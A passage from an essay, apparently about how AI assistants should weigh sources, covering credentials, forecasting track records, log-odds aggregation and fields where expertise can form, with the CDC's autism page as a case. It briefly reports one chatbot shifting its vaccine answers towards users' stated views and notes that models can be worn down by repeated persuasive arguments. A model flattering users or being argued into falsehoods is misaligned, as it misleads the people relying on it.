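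Scientific and medical bodies objected almost at once. The American Academy of Pediatrics pointed to more than 40 studies covering 5.6 million people, according to NPR's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025). Other groups wrote in the American College of Physicians' *Statement from Leading Medical, Health and Patient Advocacy Groups* (2025) that researchers around the world had studied the question for more than 25 years and had all reached the same conclusion. In December, the World Health Organization restated its position that there is no link.

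The revised page also contradicted itself. The CDC kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", with an asterisk, and explained in a footnote that it had agreed to this with the chair of the Senate's health committee, as NPR reported. Depending on whether a search system extracted the heading or the text below it, a model would have received opposite claims from the same official source.

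The CDC has since revised the page again, but in July 2026 it still told readers that the claim was not evidence-based, according to Funk (2026) in *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement*. Seitz and Armour (2026) reported in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* that by August, Kennedy's own research programme on the causes of autism had produced no evidence of a link with vaccines.

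Nobody seems to have asked chatbots the same questions before and after the change, so its effect on their answers is unknown. The closest evidence is *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), an audit of six systems published ten months after the change. A language model graded their answers about vaccine safety from 0 (anti-vaccine) to 10 (vaccines are safe and effective). When users revealed nothing about their views, GPT, DeepSeek, Mistral and Gemma all averaged above 9.6, Claude 8.4 and Grok 7.0. Grok also shifted its answers considerably towards the user's stated view of vaccines, while the other five kept to the scientific consensus. Most of these systems had evidently not turned against vaccines, but they weren't asked about the CDC's page or shown it.

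*Confident but Conflicted* (2026) comes closer to testing what an official endorsement would do. It describes an experiment that presented models with doubtful claims, including the claim that childhood vaccines cause autism, and varied the authority and evidence behind each. On the most widely debated claims, including the vaccine one, the older OpenAI model GPT-4o shifted only slightly, and only when high authority came with strong evidence. Training data contains so much about vaccines and autism that one official page may make little difference. It might make more difference for a drug that came out last year.

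### Deferring to the community instead of the office

Defenders of institutions have a good reply to the CDC case, which is that an assistant should defer to the wider scientific community, and to an agency only while it reports what that community has found. Cheng proposes something similar for courts in *The Consensus Rule*. Courts would ask jurors whether the scientific community believes that drug A causes disease X, rather than whether it does, because Cheng thinks laypeople are better able to answer the question about belief. An assistant that followed this rule would have had no reason to change its answer about autism on 19 November, because scientists hadn't changed theirs.

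The probabilities support this reply. If Kennedy's appointees would have rewritten the page whether or not vaccines cause autism, the new wording is equally likely in both cases and shouldn't change anyone's estimate. The old wording had more evidence behind it, including a study that the CDC published in 2013. The wider community is also harder to capture, because a health secretary can have a web page rewritten in a day but has no such power over foreign universities or the World Health Organization.

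However, this reply implies that an office's standing is not enough. The CDC had the same web address on 20 November as on 18 November, and nearly all the same links from other sites. A search engine that relied on those authority signals would have ranked the new page about as highly as the old one. To discount the new page, an assistant has to detect that it cites no new research, that appointees bypassed the agency's scientists and that other medical bodies object. Anderson's criteria allow this kind of judgement, but it takes much more work than checking whether a page is official.

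The reply also weakens the developer's defence against charges of favouritism. An assistant that sides with the paediatricians contradicts a US government agency, and some users will object. In an August 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center poll of US adults, 55% said the paediatricians' position was closer to their own, 18% chose the CDC's new wording, and the rest were unsure, according to International Business Times' *Most Americans Reject Vaccine-Autism Link, New Poll Finds* (2026). The developer can no longer tell the 18% that its assistant follows official sources.

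Deferring to a community of experts also requires deciding who belongs to it. Homeopaths have qualifications, journals and professional associations, and they broadly agree that homeopathy works. Most doctors think they are wrong, but homeopaths often think the same of doctors, so an assistant can't use either group's opinion of the other to decide which to follow. Anyone who defends deferring to credentials needs a reason to prefer doctors that doesn't depend on what doctors think of themselves. The most convincing reason is probably that measles became rare where doctors vaccinated against it, as they had predicted. That is a track record for the whole profession.

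## The case for deferring to measured accuracy

If doctors deserve more trust than homeopaths because the doctors' predictions about measles came true, an assistant could apply the same test to individual sources. It could look up how often an agency, economist or hobbyist has been right and weight their claims accordingly. Credentials would still matter for sources that nobody has scored.

### Keeping score

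Most public predictions are too vague to score. In *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues point out that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, depending on the context. Forecasters who are wrong can also say that the event almost happened, or that it still will. Tournaments remove most of these excuses, because everyone puts a probability on the same questions before the answers are known. Scientific rivals could also make what the paper calls reputational bets, agreeing in advance how much each result should change their minds.

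The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner made the case to a wider audience in an essay for Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). They wanted running tallies of pundits' accuracy, and they wanted advocates of a policy to say beforehand what it would achieve and what would make them say "I was wrong". Tetlock had already found in a large study that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing. But the case for keeping score holds even if experts are good at forecasting, because the tallies will show that too.

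People who rely on forecasts often don't check them. Gardner and Tetlock describe how the economist Kenneth Arrow, as a young statistician in the Second World War, found that the army's month-ahead weather forecasts were worthless. He warned his superiors and was told that the commanding general knew this but needed the forecasts "for planning purposes". An AI company could end up in a similar position, since citing an official forecast is easy to defend whether or not the forecast is any good.

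Scoring may also change how sources behave. Tetlock had to promise professionals anonymity to get them into his earlier study. The volunteers in his later tournament team, the Good Judgment Project, competed on public leader boards and showed about as little overconfidence as weather forecasters. They had also chosen to take part, and some had received training, so scoring may not fully explain the result. Still, if popular assistants gave more weight to sources with good scores, many more sources would have a reason to publish forecasts that can be scored.

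### Betting on science

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed a more radical change in *Could Gambling Save Science* (conference paper 1990, journal article 1995). He argued that universities reward academics for being popular with other academics, not for being right. Grants and tenure depend on what insiders think today, and someone proved right after being denied tenure gains little from pointing it out. Hanson acknowledged that informal reputation works better in highly experimental fields, where feedback is quick and direct.

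His alternative was a market in scientific claims, which he called idea futures. In his example, a bank sells a pair of coupons for $10, one worth $10 if it rains on Monday and the other worth $10 if it doesn't. The bank takes no risk, because it will pay out on exactly one of them. People then trade the coupons, and if the rain coupon sells for $3.20, the price implies a 32% chance of rain. The same method works for a claim about the mass of a particle, provided that somebody eventually judges it.

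Hanson's best example is Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915. When he died in 1930, his contemporaries still called it impossible, and geologists accepted it only in the 1960s. In Hanson's market, Wegener could have offered to bet at odds that implied at least a 20% chance of vindication. His opponents would have had to bet against him or leave the market's estimate at 20%. Geologists who privately found the theory plausible could have made money by betting on it, whereas supporting it publicly might have hurt their careers.

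Hanson also wanted to compute reputation scores from people's public trades. The simplest version divides the current value of someone's holdings by what they paid. This gives the most credit for being right when others disagreed. A trader who pays $2 for a coupon that ends up worth $10 scores 5, while one who pays $9 scores about 1.1. An assistant could use such scores to rank sources, as search engines use links to rank pages.

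Institutions would still have a role in such a market. Hanson imagined that an official body of geologists might judge Wegener's claim a century later, though he expected most traders to sell before then, as opinion converged. Researchers have since tried smaller markets on questions that resolve sooner. According to Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2018), some of these markets did well at predicting which of 21 social-science studies would replicate.

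### A contest open to outsiders

Hanson traced his idea to the "chemical physicians" of the seventeenth century, whom established physicians kept from teaching in British medical schools. Around 1651, the chemical physicians challenged the established ones to take 200 or 500 poor people with fevers and other illnesses, divide them by lot, treat half each, and count the funerals. Each side would put up money, with 300 florins at stake, and its degrees would not help it win.

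One argument for trusting track records is fairness, since anyone can make a forecast and a good one scores the same whoever made it. *Gambling for the Good, Trading for the Future* (2013), a law review article, calls markets in science claims "far from elitist" for this reason. An assistant that ignores an accurate forecaster who has no degree or public platform treats that person unfairly and gives its users worse forecasts.

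In practice, the contests have been less open than this suggests. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report that forecasters needed at least a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of tests. The tournament didn't test how well people without degrees forecast. Of those who qualified, 83% were men, 76% were US citizens and 64% had some postgraduate training. Building a record also takes spare time. Participants had to forecast at least 25 questions a year to get paid, and in the first year they got $150.

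### How much weight accuracy deserves

If an assistant knows how accurate its sources are, probability theory gives the weight each should get. If both answers to a yes-or-no question seem equally likely at first, and a source is right with probability p whichever answer is correct, then its "yes" multiplies the odds of "yes" by p/(1 − p), and its "no" divides them by the same amount. For the 80% source, this factor was four.

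If the sources make their errors independently, these factors multiply. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each source gets a weight of

log(p/(1 − p)),

which counts as positive for a "yes" and negative for a "no". The total is the logarithm of the odds, so the assistant should answer yes if it is above zero. (The figures below use natural logarithms.)

| How often the source is right | What its "yes" multiplies the odds by | Weight |
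|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.54 | −0.62 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 65% | 1.86 | 0.62 |
| 80% | 4 | 1.39 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 |

Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982) that no other way of combining the answers is right more often than the weighted vote. Berend and Kontorovich give a short proof in *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013). For every pattern of answers, the weighted vote picks whichever conclusion is more probable given that pattern, so a rule that disagrees with it must pick the less probable conclusion.

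A source's weight rises steeply as its accuracy approaches 100%, and going from 90% to 99% adds more weight than going from 50% to 90%. A source that is right 35% of the time is as useful as one that is right 65% of the time, because the assistant can believe the opposite of what it says. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) makes the same point about experts who are consistently wrong.

Suppose one source that is right 90% of the time says "yes", and two that are each right 65% of the time say "no". The "yes" has a weight of 2.20, and the two "no" answers have a combined weight of 1.24. The difference of 0.96 corresponds to odds of about 2.6 to one, so the probability of "yes" is about 72%, even though most of the sources said "no".

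An unweighted majority vote among these three sources would be right about 83% of the time, while the best source alone would be right 90% of the time. The weighted vote always matches the best source here, but the other two affect its confidence, which ranges from 72% if both disagree to 97% if both agree. If the best source said "yes" and four of the weaker sources said "no", the four would have a combined weight of 2.48, and the probability of yes would fall to 43%.

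If the two answers don't start out equally likely, the assistant adds the logarithm of the starting odds to the total. A claim with a starting probability of 10% would rise to only about 22% after the assistant counted the original three sources' answers.

Credentials don't appear in this formula. If an assistant knew that the bank's economist and the hobbyist were each right 80% of the time on questions like this one, it should give both a weight of 1.39, regardless of the economist's doctorate. *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2012) describes treating people as thermometers, which means using their beliefs as more or less reliable indicators of the facts. A credential is like the name of a thermometer's maker, which is of no further use to someone who already knows exactly how reliable the thermometer is.

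When a source's accuracy, p, is uncertain, a credential can still matter a great deal because it is evidence about p. Defenders of credentials can accept the whole derivation and reply that an assistant almost never knows p.

### What the formula takes for granted

The derivation assumes that the assistant knows each source's accuracy exactly. A real record gives only an estimate, which can be far off if the record is short. For example, a source that has been right five times out of five would get infinite weight.

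It also assumes that a source is equally accurate whichever answer is correct. In a quiet year, someone who says "no change" before every Fed meeting will usually be right. But that person would say the same if a cut were coming, so the assistant learns nothing from the forecast.

The calculation also assumes that the sources are independent, which Berend and Kontorovich consider much more restrictive than assuming even starting odds. If the four weaker sources in the example all took their view from one newspaper column, they should count as one source. The probability of yes would then rise from 43% to 83%, reversing the assistant's answer. Credentials might be useful here even if every source's accuracy were known, since people who trained in the same place may make the same mistakes.

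Finally, a source's record has to come from the same kind of question as the one being asked. Hanson championed Piers Corbyn, a London astrophysicist who bet on the weather with the bookmaker William Hill, whose odds came from Britain's weather service. Corbyn made 25 bets a month for six months and won 80% of them, yet the service would not make even a token bet against him. Hanson thought Corbyn had earned the right to be considered, which seems reasonable for weather forecasts. But Corbyn later became a prominent campaigner against Covid vaccines, and an assistant that trusted him on medicine because of his weather record would have made a serious mistake.

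### When to treat someone as an expert

In the simplest account, from Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006), treating someone as an expert means adopting that person's probabilities. If the weather forecaster says there is a 60% chance of rain, I believe that too. This involves trusting both her information and her judgement. If she is drunk, her judgement is suspect. If I have secretly been seeding the clouds, she lacks information that I have, and I should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding.

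Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable, since nobody should follow a forecaster who predicts that it will rain eggplants. For partial deference, he separates the question of how good an adviser is from the question of how to use the adviser's opinion once that is settled. The log-odds formula addresses the second question. Advocates of credentials and track records disagree about the first, which Elga calls huge, difficult and dependent on the subject, and he offers no general answer to it.

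Copying an expert's probabilities is also a problem when experts doubt their own expertise. Suppose Ann is the best judge of some question but isn't sure that she is. Someone who knows she is the best judge knows something she doesn't, so they shouldn't copy all her opinions, because those include her doubts about herself. A popular fix is to adopt the opinions she would have if she learned that she was the best judge. Dorst and colleagues show that this fix is too weak, because it can allow deference to an "expert" who always gives 80% probability to whichever of two possibilities is false. Anyone who followed that expert's advice would lose every even-money bet between the two.

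Their test is whether one would rather let the expert make the decision. It rules out that case and also permits deference to experts whose stated probabilities need correcting. *Local trust*, a less technical follow-up, describes an expert, Alice, who is somewhat overconfident when she says 75%. Letting her decide is still at least as good, on average, as deciding for oneself, whatever the stakes. An assistant could therefore rely on a good but slightly overconfident source while giving the user a lower probability than the source states.

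The test is equivalent to expecting the expert to be more accurate, so it supports the view that the purpose of deference is accuracy. But it doesn't specify what that expectation should be based on. A person without access to track records could reasonably expect a doctor to be more accurate than a blogger because the doctor has a medical degree.

### Answers without explanations

A good record doesn't show that a forecaster understands the subject. The hobbyist may have noticed a pattern in the Fed's decisions without knowing what causes it. A probability also doesn't explain why a rate cut is unlikely, which a user who asks about interest rates may want to know, and a student almost certainly will.

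An advocate of track records can answer that how well a source explains things is a poor guide to whether it is right. Tetlock says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that the media flock to pundits who project confidence and can build a powerful narrative around it. Hanson similarly complained that academia rewards people for telling a good story. An assistant could take its probability from the source with the best record and its explanation from a textbook or a central bank, as long as it told the user that the two came from different sources.

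Understanding should also show up in a record if the questions are varied enough. Someone who knows why the Fed cuts rates ought to do well on questions like what it would do if unemployment jumped by a point. A forecaster who has only spotted a pattern would probably do worse, especially in new conditions.

This answers only part of the objection, because an assistant sometimes needs a source's reasons to use its forecast properly. If the hobbyist gave a cut a 5% chance on Monday and a terrible jobs report came out on Tuesday, the assistant, like Elga's cloud-seeder, has information the forecaster lacked. It has to estimate what the hobbyist would say after seeing the report. That is much easier if the hobbyist wrote that the 5% depended on employment holding up than if the website shows only the number.

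## The case for judging the evidence and the conditions of expertise

On a third view, an assistant should judge the arguments and data itself where it can. Where it can't, it should ask whether the source works in a field where anyone could have become reliable. Neither credentials nor scores should be decisive. For example, an assistant that can work out how a terrible jobs report would change the hobbyist's forecast can presumably also work out what the report means for interest rates, so it may not need the hobbyist much.

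### Reading the evidence directly

Philosophers who write about deference often have in mind someone like Goldman's novice, who can't follow what the experts say. Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* describes a novice listening to two climatologists who want radically different policies, each citing atmospheric studies and complex statistics. An AI assistant can often judge such material, at least in part, because it was probably trained on the field's textbooks and can read the studies and rerun some of the statistics.

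Pregnant women often take acetaminophen because they have a fever or an infection, so a study that simply compares autism rates in children whose mothers did and didn't take it may pick up the effect of the illness. An AI assistant can look for studies that dealt with this problem, for example by comparing siblings whose mother took the drug in only one of the pregnancies. It can see that these studies are better evidence without knowing anything about the reputation of the FDA or the obstetricians.

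Nguyen is mostly interested in partial experts, people who are neither novices nor masters. The philosopher Michael Cholbi had argued that non-experts can't recognise a moral expert, and that experts can but don't need the advice. Nguyen answers that most people who seek advice are partial experts. In one of his examples, an academic adviser repeatedly challenges someone's considered views with new arguments, which that person finds better on reflection. This is a good reason to rate the adviser as the greater expert. In another, someone who knows he has a blind spot about racial sensitivity trusts a friend on it because the friend has shown good moral judgement on matters they both understand.

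An assistant could treat a review of a drug's safety in the same way. If it reads twenty of the cited papers and finds that the reviewer described them all accurately, it has some reason to trust what the reviewer reports about unpublished data.

### Arguments that only sound right

Michael Huemer defends the strong view of deference in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005), and adds that even giving up on finding the answer is usually better than evaluating the evidence oneself. The blogger Scott Alexander offers a reason in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. If false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, finding an argument convincing is no evidence for its conclusion.

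How much an assistant should trust its own reading therefore depends on how often it finds bad arguments convincing. Suppose it gives a claim a 50% chance of being true. A source that is right 80% of the time rejects the claim, which lowers that chance to 20%. The assistant then reads an independent argument for the claim and finds it convincing, as it does for 90% of true claims.

| How often arguments for false claims convince the assistant | What a convincing argument multiplies the odds by | Probability of the claim |
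|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 20% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| 20% | 4.5 | 53% |
| 10% | 9 | 69% |

The assistant should overrule the source only in the last two cases, and one of those is close. The assistant's developer could estimate the figure in the first column by testing the assistant on sound and subtly flawed arguments about questions with known answers, which would give the assistant a track record of its own.

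A good score on such a test could still mislead, because people who want to persuade an assistant can keep trying. If one false argument in ten convinces it, somebody who writes twenty independent arguments for a false claim has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of producing at least one that works. An argument found through such repeated attempts is almost worthless as evidence, however good it looks. Models can also weigh identical evidence differently depending on the name attached to it, so an assistant that appears to judge the evidence may be following a credential.

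Defenders of direct judgement can reply that everyone uses some of it, since even people who defer have to work out who the experts are and what they have concluded. Not everyone who recommends deference recommends deferring blindly. Simpson and Handfield (2025) accused the philosopher Neil Levy of thinking it rational to defer unquestioningly to anyone with expert status, but Levy (2025) replied in *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism* that they had badly mischaracterised his view.

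### Experts outside their fields

Linus Pauling won one Nobel Prize for chemistry and another for his campaign against atomic weapons. He later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. When researchers tested this and found no such effects, he accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) says Pauling was "trespassing", or passing judgement in a field without enough of its evidence or enough of the skills needed to interpret it.

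Ballantyne thinks trespassing is common because many questions belong to several fields. Palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study the extinction that ended the Cretaceous period. Whether acetaminophen causes autism is a question for pharmacologists, epidemiologists, geneticists and psychiatrists, and few people are expert in all four fields.

Trespassers may claim that their skills carry over to the new field. Ballantyne doubts this, citing research on how people transfer what they learn. In a 1941 experiment, boys in Cincinnati fired a BB gun at an underwater target. Those who had first learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the researchers changed the target's depth. But this was a small change of task, and people often fail to adjust to larger ones. Brazilian children who could do sums while selling corn and peanuts in the street couldn't solve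 similar ones on paper at school. In another study, researchers included an odd question among ordinary maths problems: if a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, how old is the captain? About three-quarters of the pupils gave a number.

It's unclear how far this applies to AI, because these experiments tested people and a language model has no home field as Pauling had chemistry. But an assistant that does well in economics may not read drug trials well, so its developer would have to test it on both. Specialists may also have evidence that the assistant lacks, such as unpublished data.

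Ballantyne advises trespassers to become experts in the second field or stop holding confident opinions on questions that require that expertise, though he thinks working with somebody from that field can also help. Levy and Varley are more lenient in *Mind the guardrails*. They think outsiders can appeal to their own skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, provided they also know whom to defer to and take the existing debate very seriously.

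In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith asks who decides that a question belongs to a field. Philosophers of religion accuse the biologist Richard Dawkins of trespassing when he writes about God. Smith doubts that these philosophers have more access to the truth about God than the clergy do, or better methods than sociologists for studying religion's effects on society. Ballantyne's definition of trespassing doesn't strictly depend on who owns a question, only on whether somebody has the relevant evidence and skills. But an AI assistant usually can't observe those, and would probably fall back on job titles.

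Trespassing is also a problem for the other two policies. An assistant that went by credentials without checking what they were for would have rated Pauling highly for his prizes, and one that went by track record would have rated Corbyn highly for his bets on the weather. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* suggests that judges and jurors can often spot a trespassing witness by examining both credentials and track record.

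### Where experts can become reliable

When an assistant can't judge the evidence, it can still ask whether a source has had any chance to learn. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions were often excellent. They expected to disagree when they compared their views, but they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they describe skilled intuition as a kind of recognition that people develop only when the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and they have long practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

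Chess meets both conditions because its rules never change and players soon find out whether they won. A master learns to recognise an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Weather forecasters find out every day whether it rained, but they predict hail less well than ordinary rain. Nurses in neonatal intensive care learned to spot life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how, so an assistant that weighed only stated arguments would have ignored them. Researchers who interviewed the nurses in detail identified the cues they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

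In long-range political forecasting, by contrast, the experts in Tetlock's early study did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible, because history is too complex and depends too much on accidents. They ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Picking stocks fails for another reason. If public information could predict how a share would do, its price would already reflect it.

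Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, which gave them the disease and would have made his track record look superb.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had already argued that competence depends on the task and the field as well as on the person. Kahneman and Klein summarise his lists of professions:

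| Good performance | Poor performance | Good at some tasks, poor at others |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

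Kahneman and Klein think that people in most professions are usually skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. An auditor may be very good with hard figures, such as the money customers owe, and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. So an assistant should consider what a source has had the chance to learn as well as the source's profession.

An obstetrician, for example, usually learns within hours how a delivery went. But a child's autism diagnosis comes years after the pregnancy, too late to be useful feedback. An obstetrician's personal impression of whether acetaminophen causes autism therefore deserves little weight. This doesn't count against the college's guidance to the extent that it relies on studies, because Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, not to statistical evidence.

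An assistant may do better with a simple formula than with any expert's intuition when cues are weak. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared human judges with mechanical rules. The rules were more accurate in 63 studies and the humans in 8, with no difference in the other 65. Much of the rules' advantage came from consistency, since people often judge the same case differently on different days.

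Knowing that a field allows skill doesn't tell an assistant who has it. This approach also can't replace track records, because finding out which fields allow skill can itself require them. Kahneman and Klein say the outcome of Tetlock's study wasn't obvious when he began, and it took years of scored forecasts to show that the experts had no advantage.

### Fields where only experts can recognise experts

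Anybody can see whether a mechanic has fixed a car. Most people can't check a result in particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on the field, and anybody can see that reactors work. Nguyen calls a field a "cognitive island" if it has no test that outsiders can understand and no link to another field that has one. He thinks morality and aesthetics are likely examples, and mentions macroeconomics as a possible one.

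In a field that is a cognitive island, people have to use their own judgement of the subject to choose experts, so those with bad judgement choose bad experts, who then make that judgement worse. If economics were such a field, libertarian economists would treat agreement from other libertarians as confirmation and dismiss the Marxists, and the Marxists would do the reverse. This could happen even if everyone were diligent and honest. An assistant whose training had given it a skewed view of economics could make the same mistake, and it would pass the error on to all its users.

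Trusting everybody equally doesn't reliably lead people to the truth. Nguyen describes computer models by Bert Baumgaertner in which simulated people let everyone influence them. They moved towards the truth only if confident people were more likely to be right. Otherwise, whichever beliefs were already entrenched spread.

One reply is that fields are isolated from outside checks to different degrees. Outsiders may struggle to judge a macroeconomic theory, but they can check any prediction it makes about next year's inflation. An assistant that knows many fields can also find more links between them than a layperson can. It might find a mistake in an economist's statistics even if it can't judge the theory. Such checks don't help much with moral questions, where Nguyen concludes that people who disagree deeply will never accept the same method of certifying experts.

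### Reporting who disagrees

On such questions, an assistant can explain who disagrees and why without choosing a side. On acetaminophen, it could describe the FDA's letter, the college's reply and the later review that supported the college. It could also explain how much of the two bodies' disagreement is about the evidence and how much is about the caution a possible risk deserves. Users could then apply their own values to the decision.

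Even this modest policy requires the assistant to judge whose disagreement is worth mentioning and how much space it deserves. If the assistant gives one sentence to forty studies and another to a single critic, users may conclude that scientific opinion is evenly split.

The policy fails people who have to act. In one of Nguyen's examples, a teacher must decide immediately whether to report a student for plagiarism. Thinking it through would take the teacher a month, so the teacher sensibly takes the advice of a friend who reaches the same conclusions in moments. A pregnant woman with a fever tonight must also decide now whether to take the drug. If the assistant thinks the evidence clearly favours the college, it should tell her so.

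The same problem arises with money. Suppose a borrower can fix the rate on a loan today or wait until after the Fed's March meeting. Waiting will save $1,000 if the Fed cuts rates and cost $400 if it doesn't, so waiting makes sense only if the chance of a cut is above about 29% (400/1,400). One forecaster says 10% and another says 40%. Waiting would cost the borrower $260 on average if the first is right, and save $160 on average if the second is. If an assistant only reports both forecasts, the borrower still won't know whether to wait. If the assistant's own estimate is 15%, the assistant should say so and explain why it leans towards the lower forecast.

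## Whether standing predicts accuracy

Suppose the forecaster who gave the borrower a 10% chance of a rate cut is a famous professor, and the one who said 40% is a junior lecturer. Whether the assistant should lean towards the professor is partly an empirical question, and researchers have scored enough experts to give a rough answer. Some studies compare experts with laypeople, while others compare eminent experts with ordinary ones. People who cite the results often mix up these comparisons, but standing seems to predict accuracy much less well in the second.

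### Twenty years of political forecasts

People who distrust experts usually cite Tetlock's early study, published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. According to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he followed 284 people from politics, universities, business and journalism for 20 years and asked them for predictions inside and outside their fields. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or gaining strength at the next election. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that the experts rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10.

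WNYC reports a total of more than 82,000 predictions, while the Long Now Foundation (2007) gives 28,000 in its summary of a talk by Tetlock. The two sources are probably counting the same answers differently, since three ratings on each of 28,000 questions would make 84,000.

Tetlock could not find any field in which the experts clearly beat even crude rules, such as predicting that a recent trend would continue. They were also badly overconfident, which he described to Knowledge at Wharton as the book's major finding. But they easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, a result that people rarely mention, as Collins points out in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*. (The newspaper readers in Kahneman and Klein's summary are closer to specialists forecasting outside their own subject, who follow the news but have no special training in it.)

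Neither years of experience nor forecasting in their own field made a difference to the experts' accuracy. In the investment column *Foxes More Right Than Hedgehogs*, Swedroe adds that doctorates and access to classified information made virtually no difference either.

Experts who advised policymakers and spoke to the media more often tended to be more overconfident, as did those whose names got more Google results, according to Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* Tetlock suggested that overconfident experts appeal to the media and may also be keener on attention. A search engine that ranks pages by links would probably favour the same people.

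Better forecasters did differ from worse ones in how they thought. Tetlock called some of them hedgehogs, because they knew one big thing and applied it to everything, and others foxes, because they drew on many ideas and held their conclusions tentatively. The foxes did significantly better, as *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* recounts. No degree certifies that a source thinks like a fox, but an assistant might be able to tell from the way the source argues.

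In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Gardner complain that people turned Tetlock's finding about the average expert into the claim that all expert forecasts are useless, which they call nonsense. The study also has clear limits. Many of its questions were about events years away, in the kind of field where Kahneman and Klein expect intuition to fail. Apart from the students, nearly everyone in it was already a professional, so it provides little evidence about how experts compare with the general public.

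### Experts against laypeople

In April 2020, Recchia and colleagues asked 140 British experts and 2,086 British laypeople to predict how the Covid pandemic would look by the end of the year. The experts were statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians, epidemiologists and one virologist. The table shows each group's median answers, with a separate column for laypeople who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test.

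| Prediction for the end of 2020 | Experts | Numerate laypeople | All laypeople | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| UK infections | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 | about 6.4 million |
| UK deaths per 1,000 infections | 9.5 | 30 | 40 | 11.8 |
| Worldwide deaths per 1,000 infections | 10 | 30 | 50 | 4.55 |

The experts did best on every question, though on deaths they were not much better than the numerate laypeople, and everybody was far too optimistic. For each question, participants also gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer. Well-calibrated ranges would capture three of the four outcomes on average. The experts' ranges captured 1.8, those of the numerate laypeople 0.7 and those of laypeople as a whole 0.5. The experts were overconfident, but relying on a random member of the public instead would have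 been much worse.

Recchia and colleagues recruited their experts through social media, and only 19 were epidemiologists. The four questions also overlapped a good deal. Three of the outcomes in the table rest on estimates by a team at Imperial College London, because nobody could count every infection. The experts may have done well on the death rates only because they knew the early published estimates. Knowing those estimates is an advantage over most laypeople, but a smaller one over an assistant that can look them up.

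*Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic* found the same pattern in a British survey from March 2020, in which healthcare workers predicted better than other people but still poorly. More specialised experts were overconfident too. In the same month, 18 American experts in modelling infectious disease estimated how many US cases there would be on 29 March, less than two weeks ahead. Their combined forecast gave an 80% chance that the count would be between 10,500 and 81,500. The actual count was 139,061, above the highest figure that 15 of the 18 had considered plausible.

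*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, 2023) describes two tournaments in which teams of social scientists forecast monthly changes in things like political polarisation and life satisfaction. On average, they were no more accurate than simple statistical models, such as one that assumed the future would match the historical average. They also did no better than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public.

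Combining forecasts cancels out many individual mistakes, which may have helped the public. Among the researchers, those with scientific expertise in the topic they were forecasting did better than those without it, as did those who used simpler models and based their predictions on past data. The finding about expertise gives some support to trusting credentials, if they are specific enough. A doctorate in psychology is a poor guide to how accurately someone will forecast polarisation, but a record of research on polarisation may be a better one.

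Whether experts outperform others can also depend on how researchers score accuracy. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked 208 academics, mostly economists and psychologists, to predict the results of an experiment with nearly 10,000 online workers. The workers alternately pressed the "a" and "b" keys as many times as they could in ten minutes. Their motivation varied between groups, and examples included a bonus, a donation to charity and a comparison with other people. The academics saw the results for three groups and predicted the average score in the other 15.

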